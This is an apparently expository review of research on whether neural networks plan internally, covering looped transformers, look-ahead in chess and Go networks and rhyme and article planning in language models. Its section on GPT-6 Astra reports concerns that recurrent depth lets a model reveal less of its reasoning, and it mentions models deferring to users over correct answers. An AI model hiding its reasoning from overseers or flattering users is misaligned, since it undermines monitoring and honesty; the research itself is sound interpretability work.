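NicholasKees and janus worried that a transformer would have to learn a separate copy of each search step for every layer. Training can produce such copies, as Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) found in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*. They studied a small transformer trained to find the path from the root of a tree to a given leaf. The model worked backward from the leaf. In successive layers, attention heads looked up the parent of the current node, so it climbed about one level per layer. For longer paths, it also traced other stretches of the tree in parallel and joined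 them later.

Every node in a tree has at most one parent, so a route traced backward never forks. The model works out the route before taking its first step, but it doesn't have to compare alternatives, so the process is less like search than it may seem.

Researchers know more about how maze-solving transformers represent a maze than about how they choose a route. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies and colleagues (2024) found attention heads that gather each square's connections in one place. The researchers could also edit this internal map, though adding a connection was easier than removing one. These edits show that the models use the map, but not that they compare routes on it.

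Models trained on routes through a grid do not always learn a map of it. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) describes GPT-2 models trained on grid navigation, one to predict the next step of random walks and others to produce shortest paths. The random-walk model computed its position from the directions in its input, and by its middle layers it no longer needed to refer back to them. It used a simple heuristic when the input contained only a few steps and the map when it contained more. The shortest-path models relied on the input directions in every layer. Further training on random walks helped one of them generalize but did not change its method.

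All these models had the same basic architecture, but only the ones trained to reach goals lacked a map. We can therefore infer little about whether or how a language model plans from the fact that it is a transformer.

### Running the same layers again

Something like the Sokoban network's procedure should be easiest to find in looped models, because they can learn one step and repeat it. Some of the clearest examples are networks that solve mazes. Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent networks on small mazes and found that they could solve larger ones by running for more iterations, but that their solutions got worse if they ran for too long. Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, largely fixed this by feeding the maze back in at every iteration and changing the training method. Their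 networks trained on 9 by 9 mazes and solved 59 by 59 ones.

Looped language models use the same idea for text. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) describes several with downloadable weights. Nanbeige 4.2 runs its whole stack of layers twice, and Ouro runs its stack four times. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model released in 2025, has two initial layers, four repeated layers, and two final layers. Like Bansal and colleagues' networks, it receives the original input again on every loop.

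| Network | Layers with their own weights | Layer applications per move or token |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network, DRC(3,3) | 3 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 93 |
| Nanbeige 4.2 | 22 | 44 |
| Ouro | 48 | 192 |
| Huginn, with 30 loops | 8 | 124 |

How much looping helps depends on the task. Raschka recounts that Huginn's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for everyday scenes, stops improving much after about eight loops, while school mathematics and programming problems benefit from more. In a separate set of experiments, looping barely changed how many facts a model could memorize but improved its multi-step mathematics. This is roughly what we'd expect if the extra serial steps help with reasoning. For Nanbeige, though, adding a third pass brought only a small gain and made training slower and less stable.

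Most looped language models also lack one of the Sokoban network's two kinds of recurrence. They repeat layers within a token but don't carry their final state over to the next one. The full-bandwidth transformer, a 2026 design, carries it over by feeding each token's final activations into the forward pass for the next token. A one-billion-parameter version produced shorter reasoning on mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but its reasoning was no longer shorter after instruction tuning.

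Carrying activations from one token to the next can add far more depth than repeating layers within a token. Running the 60-layer transformer from the earlier calculation twice per token raises its depth from 4,920 to 9,840. If it instead carried its final activations through 1,000 tokens, it could perform a chain of nearly five million operations without writing any of it out. This full-bandwidth design is therefore closer to how the Sokoban network keeps developing a plan from one move to the next.

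### When a looped model changes its answer

In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) looked for search inside Huginn. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of loops, so its final layers can produce an answer from the state after any loop. This let Cui and Ye see what the model would have answered after each of 30 loops. They used 260 four-option multiple-choice questions and shuffled the options 25 times to cancel out any preference for a position.

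When asked what starfish are classified as, the model at first spread its probability about evenly over the options, then gave the most to "fish", and finally to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a backtrack when one option led for at least three loops in a row, a different option later led for at least three, and the model ended on that second option. This happened in 32% of cases. In 72% of backtracks, the first option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question, and in 52% the second option was correct.

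The probabilities also took longer to settle on harder questions, needing 54% more loops when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated to the question. (The abstract instead describes a 54% reduction for the easier questions, which would be a larger effect.) When none of the options was correct, the probabilities stayed spread out for all 30 loops.

Two of these figures are less striking against a better baseline, though both are still well above chance. Cui and Ye compare the 72% with the 25% expected from picking one of four options at random. But their percentages for the three wrong options add up to 100%, so one in three is the fairer comparison. A model that switched from a wrong answer to one of the other three at random would also be correct a third of the time, compared with the 52% they observed.

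It is much less clear that this is search. Suppose "fish" immediately gets a score of 1 because it resembles the wording of the question, while "echinoderm" gains 0.3 per loop as the model retrieves facts about starfish. "Fish" leads for three loops, and "echinoderm" overtakes it on the fourth, with a score of 1.2. Cui and Ye would count this as backtracking, even though the model never evaluated "fish" and rejected it. Slow accumulation of evidence could also explain why plausible wrong options delay the answer.

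The question also supplied all four options, so the model did not have to generate candidates. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues traced backtracking to negative values at walls and could stop it by changing those values. Cui and Ye changed the answer options but did not edit the model's activations. A comparable experiment would look for a signal that suppresses "fish" and remove it. If the model then stayed with "fish", this would suggest that it had been checking and rejecting that option. If it still switched to "echinoderm" at the same point, accumulation would be the better explanation.

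The experiment shows that a looped language model can revise an answer before writing anything. This kind of backtracking search requires that ability, but the ability alone doesn't show that the model is searching this way. Cui and Ye studied a single model and note that results may differ for larger models or open-ended tasks.

### Is any frontier model looped?

Nobody outside the AI companies knows for certain whether any frontier model uses recurrence, but the most likely case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Shortly before its release in September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that part of the model was looped and that OpenAI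 researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused. He said the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" but did not say whether the model was looped. Raschka considers looping highly likely, though he notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement. In November, Sheffield and colleagues still treated looping as unconfirmed. They thought OpenAI's models just before Astra might have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

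Anthropic has not published the design of Claude Mythos, so any claim that it uses recurrence is speculation. Tech Newsday's *Open-source project proposes loop-based architecture for Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) covers an outside group's attempt to reconstruct the design. The group proposed a looped transformer as a hypothesis to test.

Developers have a reason to use looping. According to Raschka, a September 2026 study of models with up to 54 billion parameters estimated that looped versions need 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. But a frontier model that runs a deep stack of layers two or three times would still differ greatly from the Sokoban network. It would have dozens of different layers, so it would depend less on learning one small step that works when repeated many times.

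A model like Huginn is a closer match, and whoever runs it can choose eight, 32 or 64 loops without retraining it. Partly for this reason, several of the safety experts Kahn cited worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it.

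## Look-ahead in chess and Go networks

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program that combines a neural network with a hand-written search. Researchers studying look-ahead remove the search and keep the network, which they usually also call "Leela". The network takes a position and outputs a move in one forward pass. It looks ahead without recurrence or written-out reasoning.

The version they have studied most is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token. Each square can draw on information from every other square, whereas a language model's tokens can draw only on earlier ones. To score a move, the network combines its final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

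| | Sokoban network | Leela | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.29 million | 109 million | 2.8 trillion |
| Layer applications per move or token | 9 | 15 | 93 |
| Task | One kind of puzzle | Chess | Almost any text |

Leela's developers built it to win games, not to demonstrate planning, and no simple algorithm solves chess. In both respects, Leela is closer to a language model than a Sokoban network is. But chess is a small domain with fixed rules, and stronger programs can supply the correct sequence of moves, so researchers know which future moves to look for inside the network.

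### Trained on the results of search

The Sokoban networks learned from rewards alone, but Leela learned from a search program. To produce training games, the full program plays against itself and chooses each move by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. The network suggests moves to explore and estimates who is winning in each position the search reaches. Moves that look good receive more visits. If $N(a)$ is the number of visits to move $a$, the network's training target for that move is

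$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)}{\sum_b N(b)},$$

and training minimizes $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$, where $p(a)$ is the probability the network gives the move.

Suppose the network gives a knight sacrifice a probability of only 5%, but the search finds that it wins and spends 600 of its 800 visits on it. The network is trained on the visit counts, not the search tree, so its target for the move is 75%. Training therefore pushes the network to favor, in a single pass, a move that the search needed 800 visits to find.

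Leela's look-ahead may therefore be a compressed version of a search algorithm that people wrote. The network was not shown the steps of that search, so it had to develop its own way of predicting the result. But it received a detailed training target for every position, whereas the Sokoban network learned to plan from delayed rewards. This makes Leela better evidence that networks can internalize an existing search algorithm than that they can develop search on their own.

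### Chess "without search"

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can learn to imitate a search program. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion examples. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates.

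The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level there. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, nearly matching the score of the older program AlphaZero with 400 steps of search. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so the network could not have solved most of the puzzles by memorizing those positions.

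An earlier version of the paper was titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, but both "grandmaster-level" and "without search" need qualifying. The network's rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why this was lower than its rating against people: people resign lost positions while programs play on, programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

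The network also runs once for every legal move, about 30 times per turn, and the player picks the move with the highest predicted value. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes this as emulating a search one move deep. Stockfish also helped to finish won games. The training labels gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, so the network was not trained to prefer mate in three to mate in five and sometimes switched between winning plans. When its top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the player used Stockfish's choice among them.

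The one-move search probably does not account for most of the strength. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament in which Leela's network chose its moves in a single pass and was rated 2292, compared with 2299 for their own network. (They describe that version of Leela as convolutional, but researchers who later examined its layers found a transformer.) Monroe and Chalmers, who develop Leela networks, tried both methods with a newer model of 243 million parameters. Trying every legal move raised its rating only from 2347 to 2385, but cut its failure rate on puzzles, where a single move decides the game, from 6.5% to 2.4%.

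These results don't show whether a network searches internally. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a smaller model while keeping its parameter count fixed, on the theory that layers might carry out successive steps of a search. Models with eight or more layers solved about 80% of puzzles, compared with 55% for two layers and 41% for four. Apart from the odd drop from two layers to four, this fits the theory, but depth also helps with many tasks that involve no search.

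### Finding the third move

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* reports the first direct examination of Leela's activations for signs of future moves. In one of its puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The paper counts each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. To see the point of the sacrifice, a player must consider the rook move before moving the knight.

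Many puzzles can be solved with a good rule of thumb. To remove these, Jenner and colleagues used a much weaker chess network with 390,000 parameters. They started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded any in which the weak network gave a probability above 10% to any of the solver's correct moves. They kept the rest only if Leela gave each of those moves at least 50% and the weak network gave the opponent's reply a fairly high probability, which left about 22,500 puzzles. In effect, they were studying whatever allows Leela to outperform the weak network.

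Jenner and colleagues also used the weak network to design the interventions. To get a second input for patching, they generated hundreds of small changes to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They kept changes that made Leela abandon the winning move but barely affected the weak network. Such changes matter for reasons that simple heuristics miss.

They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the activations at one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position. They measured the effect in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct first move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability from 50% to 13%. The most important other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, excluding the altered square and the first move's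 landing square, which should matter anyway. The network was therefore storing information that affected its choice of first move on the square where the third move would land.

One attention head, head 12 in layer 12, carries much of this information back to the choice of first move. It often passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Its attention pattern has 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the entry for this pair to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing all the other 4,095.

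Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the future move. Leela has 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads might compute what the rook would attack from its destination square. Jenner and colleagues blocked information from leaving that square through the heads for the piece being moved. In 60% of puzzles with longer solutions, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

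Finally, they trained a probe that takes the first move as given and predicts the third. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe was not simply solving the puzzles itself.

These results are strong evidence of look-ahead, but the filter favored puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. Such puzzles made up 47% of the set before filtering and 83% after. In the other 17%, nearly all the effects were weaker, and the special entry in head 12 mattered less than the rest of that head. Much of what Jenner and colleagues found may be a mechanism for handling sacrifices.

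### Longer lines and rival moves

A follow-up by Diogo Cruz, *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025), sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same squares. The same head carried information back from the fifth and seventh moves as well as the third, if the squares followed a suitable pattern. It responded most strongly when a player's move and the opponent's reply landed on one square and the player's next move landed on another. It responded to this pattern both at moves one to three and at moves three to five. Leela had therefore learned a component that it can use at several points in a line of play, even though none of its layers repeat.

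This ability weakens for moves further ahead. A probe for the seventh move, the player's fourth, did only somewhat better than one on a random network. The mechanism also varies with the kind of position. Head 12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, and a neighboring head is more active when it doesn't. In three-move puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, no single head mattered much.

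Learned search would also require Leela to compare lines. Cruz found 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two good first moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the square of the *third* move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the *first* move of the other. Leela was therefore following both lines, and what it computed about each affected its choice.

However, Leela may never compare the two leading moves directly. The probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so anything that weakens one leading move strengthens the other. Two separate look-ahead processes feeding into one output would therefore produce the same result as a comparison. This fits a loose definition of search, since there are two candidates, some evaluation of each and a final choice. The Sokoban network does more, because its rival routes suppress each other through weights that researchers can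 identify.

Patching the squares of the opponent's moves also had little effect in either study, unless the player's own move landed there too. This is surprising because a chess search normally considers how the opponent will respond. Probes could read some information about the opponent's moves, so Leela may represent them in a form that patching a single square misses. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot determine whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

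### Solutions that the network throws away

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solved, so Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked at ones it failed. They adapted the logit lens, which passes the activations from a middle layer straight to the network's output stage. This shows what move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at that layer.

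In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues used nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues and collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice. In 68% of cases, Leela replaced the solution with a quiet move that neither captured anything nor gave check. Nearly half the solutions ended in checkmate, often one move after the opponent's reply.

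When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these positions, they found the same patterns. The third move's landing square was unusually important, and head 12 passed its information back. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. These results count against the explanation that look-ahead had failed and a middle layer had found the right move by luck. Cutting the single entry in head 12 also removed the solution from first place in 29.9% of the forgotten puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the next-to-last layer still preferred the solution.

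Something later in the network must therefore have overruled the solution. In 63% of forgotten puzzles, it survived until the feed-forward block of the very last layer. To see what changes between layers, Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish's old hand-written measures of features such as king safety and threats. If $c(s)$ is the value of a feature in position $s$, and move $m$ leads to position $s_m$, a layer's preference for that feature is

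$$\Delta c = \sum_m p(m)\,[c(s_m) - c(s)],$$

where $p(m)$ is the probability that the layer gives to move $m$. A layer that favors moves protecting its own king will have a high value for king safety. Early and middle layers leaned toward attack, while the late layers put more weight on safety.

The researchers then steered the network away from this caution. The most effective edit, just before the final layer, made it less responsive to the opponent's threats and recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same edit, Leela solved 519 more puzzles from a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

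This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, though the recovery rate probably overstates how many solutions the edit uncovered. Most of the correct answers are aggressive, so making a network more aggressive should raise its score even on puzzles where it has calculated nothing. The edited network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved. The experiment on head 12, not the steering, is the best evidence that look-ahead had found the discarded solutions.

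When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the training objective doesn't explain the forgetting either. The network would have learned to play the solutions if these positions had come up in training. Instead, it seems to have learned from ordinary games that safe moves are usually better, and to have applied this where it was wrong. The late layers are still very useful overall. Playing the moves read from the next-to-last layer gives a rating of about 1670, compared with 2268 for the full network.

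Leela has the information it needs to correct its choice. A separate output estimates the chance of winning, and in 97% of forgotten puzzles it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose. But comparing moves this way requires another forward pass for each move, which the network does not do without the full program's search.

### When a mechanism does not decide the move

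Sandmann and colleagues' results weaken an inference that much of this research relies on. Even causal evidence that a network computes a plan does not establish that the plan determines what the network does. In one forgotten puzzle, removing the special entry in head 12 reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. By the usual standard, that is a large causal effect on the log odds, but it did not change Leela's move, which was wrong either way.

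An experiment should therefore measure how often an intervention changes the action, as well as how much it shifts the probabilities. The Sokoban experiments did this, and edits to the box channels usually forced a different move.

Missing the right move also doesn't show that a network failed to look ahead. Leela missed a mate in two that it had found and then discarded. For the same reason, failures on planning tasks are weak evidence that a language model lacks the machinery to plan. Sandmann and colleagues point to studies in which language models had the correct answer in a middle layer but gave a wrong one, either because the prompt contained false examples or because the models deferred to the user. Those studies did not involve planning, but they suggest that late layers override earlier ones in language models too.

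### Reading ladders in Go

In contrast, Go networks can learn the results of a search without seeming to follow the moves. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) studied Leela Zero, a Go program that learned from its own tree search much as Leela Chess Zero did. Its network is convolutional, with 40 blocks of layers and 47 million parameters.

Du focused on ladders. In a ladder, the attacker threatens to capture some stones, the defender extends them by one stone, and the attacker threatens them again. The stones form a staircase across the board until they reach the edge, where the attacker captures them all. If the defender already has a stone (a ladder breaker) in the path, the threatened stones can connect to it and escape. Beginners learn to trace the path across the board before starting a ladder.

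Leela Zero's network can judge simple ladders in one pass. In 50 pairs of positions, it gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Du then patched activations from the positions with a breaker into those without. Replacing one of the 256 channels, in the first five blocks, produced 79.9% of the difference. The next most important channel produced 15.7%.

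The details suggest that this is a shortcut, though it resembles look-ahead. Information can spread at most two squares per block in this network, and the channel registered the breaker about as soon as the information could arrive, which left little time to work through the ladder move by move. The channel also behaved almost identically when Du shifted a stone so that there was no ladder. It probably detects defending stones in a certain direction, and other parts of the network determine whether a ladder makes them relevant. Du did not find out how the channel forms. Ladders in the other three directions each seem to have a similar channel.

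Training on the results of search therefore doesn't always produce look-ahead. If a pattern on the board predicts the outcome, a network can learn that pattern instead. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) had earlier shown which patterns might be available, by training probes on two Go networks to predict terms that human commentators use, including "ladder". Such a probe tests whether a network recognizes a ladder, but not whether it looks ahead through the ladder's moves.

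An expert Go player replied to Du that these networks learn "heuristics on top of heuristics" rather than a general, correct algorithm. The player cited positions in which Leela Zero could not tell that a large group of stones was one move from capture. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack that exploits such a mistake in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by capturing a large ring-shaped group that KataGo wrongly considers safe. The attack works even when KataGo searches with ten million visits per move. One of the researchers learned to carry it out by hand and beat several superhuman programs.

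The expert suggested that the network counts a group's safe internal spaces by passing a tally from stone to stone. If the stones form a ring, the tally could return to where it started, and the network could count the same space twice. Convolutional networks might be especially prone to this because they pass information between neighboring squares. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested whether the architecture was responsible by training a Go program with a transformer. That program lost to the same kind of attack. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a web page by the research organization FAR AI, lists five other superhuman programs with the same weakness.

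Here a finding carried over from one architecture to another, while the game and the training method stayed much the same. The researchers suspect that self-play training causes the error, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to learn about rings. If so, a shared training method would be a better sign than a shared architecture that a finding will carry over, at least for this kind of error.

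### From chess to language models

Leela shows that a network of fixed depth can follow a line of play several moves ahead. But Leela has a convenient place to store each future move, the square where the piece will land. A language model has no tokens yet for the words it is going to write, so it would have to store a plan somewhere else.

Leela's training is a less reliable guide. A published proof or finished program often records the result of a long search without the failed attempts, so learning to predict it might reward compressed search in the same way. But the text shows only what one author chose, whereas Leela's targets compare the legal moves in each position. A language model can learn some chess from text. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 OpenAI model, solved 66.5% of Ruoss and colleagues' puzzles, but that score does not show whether it looked ahead.

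Outcome reinforcement learning is closer to Leela's training, as Sandmann and colleagues point out. In both cases, the model guides a search and then learns from the results. For a language model, the search consists of sampling several solutions. But tree search can correct the network's initial evaluation of a move by examining what happens after it, whereas sampling finds a solution only if the model already produces it occasionally. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of trying the right approach and makes 16 attempts, it has about a 1.6% chance of finding it at least once. A bias like Leela's caution could therefore persist through this kind of training, because the model would rarely sample the alternatives that would correct it.

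Jenner and colleagues' use of a weaker network is the method that carries over most directly. Many language models come in several sizes, so researchers could select problems that a large model solves and a small one fails, then look for small edits to a problem that change only the large model's answer. They would still need to know the correct intermediate steps in advance, which is easier for a programming task than for an essay. The selected problems could show that a language model looks ahead when a task requires it, but not how often it does so.

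## Plans found inside language models, compared with those found in Sokoban networks

A language model's activations can carry information about words it has not written yet. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used the activations on a single token in GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, to predict what the model would write beyond the next token. At some layers, these predictions matched the model's own later predictions more than 48% of the time.

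A model's later words can be predictable even if it hasn't planned them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, although counting requires no plan.

### Preparing for later words

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations for such results. In "pre-caching", the model computes something at the current token that only later tokens need. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes what it needs for the next token, which happens to be useful later too.

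Ordinary training can produce either. If $\ell_j$ is the model's error at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ is the copy of the weights that it uses at position $i$, the training signal is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i}\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j.$$

The terms with $j > i$ adjust the computation at one position to help a later prediction. Wu and colleagues trained models without these terms, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still use its earlier activations, but training never adjusts those activations to help later predictions.

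The first experiment used an artificial task that requires preparation. A two-layer transformer reads a stream of numbers and usually has to repeat the current one. Occasionally, it must instead apply a complicated function to each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results, which is only practical if it computed the function for each number as it arrived. Even when the sum was required only 1% of the time, so that about 90% of the preparatory work was never used, the ordinary model learned to prepare. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

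For ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model had a prediction error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier tokens had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the improvement that comes from reading them. The gap between normal and myopic training widened in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, so the GPT-2 result may understate how much current models prepare.

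*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested whether pre-caching explains why probes can read future tokens. In Google's Gemma 2 models, the features most attributable to pre-caching contributed less to predicting tokens up to five places ahead than features the model needed immediately. Much of what probes like those of Pal and colleagues detect is therefore probably breadcrumbs.

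The task also affects how far ahead this information extends. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that in models trained on an artificial grammar, the computation before the first output mostly contained information about the next few tokens. In models trained to find paths, that computation also contained a good deal of information about later tokens.

Some probes predict broader properties of a response. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a model's activations on the prompt to predict the length of its answer, the number of reasoning steps, the characters in a story and the final choice on a multiple-choice question. They interpreted this as planning.

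Hanna and Ameisen checked one such case by intervening. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence introducing an animal. In Llama-3-8B, one of the models that Dong and colleagues had studied, a probe on the prompt's last token predicted the animal with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7. But when Hanna and Ameisen replaced all the activations on that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. The model could have recovered its original choice from the rest of the prompt, which was unchanged. Still, the activations on the token where the probe worked had little effect on which animal the model chose. The wording before the animal also showed little preparation for it, since "small, curious" fits a rabbit as well as a fox.

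### A rhyme chosen before the line

The first causal evidence of planning in a language model came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it generated the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The edit also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, replacing a comparison with a plain description. When they inserted "green", which doesn't rhyme, Haiku ended the line with that word.

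This comes close to the evidence a skeptic would find hardest to explain. Without writing any reasoning, Haiku represented a word it did not use and switched to that word when its first choice was suppressed. But the experiment does not show that Haiku compared the lines the two words would produce. Both words rhyme with "grab it", so the sound alone could activate both, and Haiku could then use the more strongly activated one without any further evaluation.

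*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the evidence is a few examples from one closed model, which outside researchers cannot examine. The later studies therefore used models with downloadable weights.

### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen used the Haiku result to define planning by two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word or concept causes the model to write it later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that lead up to that word or concept. For example, a model completing "The capital of Texas" may represent "Austin" before it writes "is". This could be forward planning but is unlikely to be backward planning, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

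The choice between "a" and "an" provides a simple test of planning. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an accountant". Choosing "an" over the more common "a" depends on a word the model has not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen tested this in five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, which ranged from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. All five usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

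The smaller models sometimes failed even when they had worked out the answer. In a similar task, the models had to say how many animals remained after some had left. Small models found the right number but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to trace how the models produced "a" or "an". A transcoder is an auxiliary network that reproduces the output of a feed-forward block using a small number of active units, called features, each of which ideally responds to one concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the description of the job activated features for "accountant", which then activated features that raised the probability of "an" as the next token.

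They then edited the features for the planned word. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where a model had correctly written it. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the model had wrongly written "a", but boosting the same number of randomly chosen features did not help. Neither edit had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because models write "a" by default and need the planned word only to override it.

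Boosting also worked in the models with four and eight billion parameters. These models had a rudimentary form of the same mechanism, but far fewer of the planning features were active when the models failed.

A simpler explanation, without planning, would be that the "accountant" features directly raise the score of "an" because the two words often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the edits while freezing all the other features, which blocked any effect through intermediate steps. The edits became much weaker, and boosting did harm as often as it helped. The model therefore relies on the intermediate features to produce "an", as the planning explanation predicts.

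The mechanism works better for some kinds of grammar than others. For the Spanish articles "el" and "la", the models had few planning features, and the edits had little effect. Chinese requires a particular measure word between a number and a noun, much as English has "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In a small test, swapping the planned noun's features produced the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting where planning most improves their predictions. They also suggest that reinforcement learning could add pressure to plan.

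### Couplets with little preparation

The article task tests for planning only two tokens ahead, so Hanna and Ameisen also used couplets. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had the Qwen-3 models write the second. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time.

In one example, the first line ended with "stayed" and the model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model showed little sign of planning when it started this line. About halfway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line became active. They made the model attend back to the end of the first line and copy the "-ayed" sound forward, which led to "laid". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted these features near the start of a line, the larger models rhymed more than two words early and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

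Researchers tested forward planning by suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and inserting those from another couplet. The largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so these features influenced the final word.

To test backward planning, they removed the last word from the original second line and from the line the model wrote under steering, then had the model complete both while still steering it toward the new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it than after the original line. It produced the rhyme about equally often after both, so although steering had changed the middle of the line, the change didn't make the new rhyme more likely.

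The models showed signs of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features in ordinary stories, the models sometimes produced a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream" for the feature "dream". Larger models did this more often, but even the largest produced the word, stayed coherent and adapted the phrase in only about 10% of attempts.

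### Present at the line break, but rarely used there

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where models store the rhyme. They studied 14 models from three families: Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3. The largest had 70 billion parameters.

Probes were trained to predict the second line's rhyming word from activations at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. In the largest model of each family, these probes clearly outperformed probes on the first word of the new line. On ordinary text, similar probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency. The information at the line break therefore seems specific to the rhyming task, and it became easier to read in larger models.

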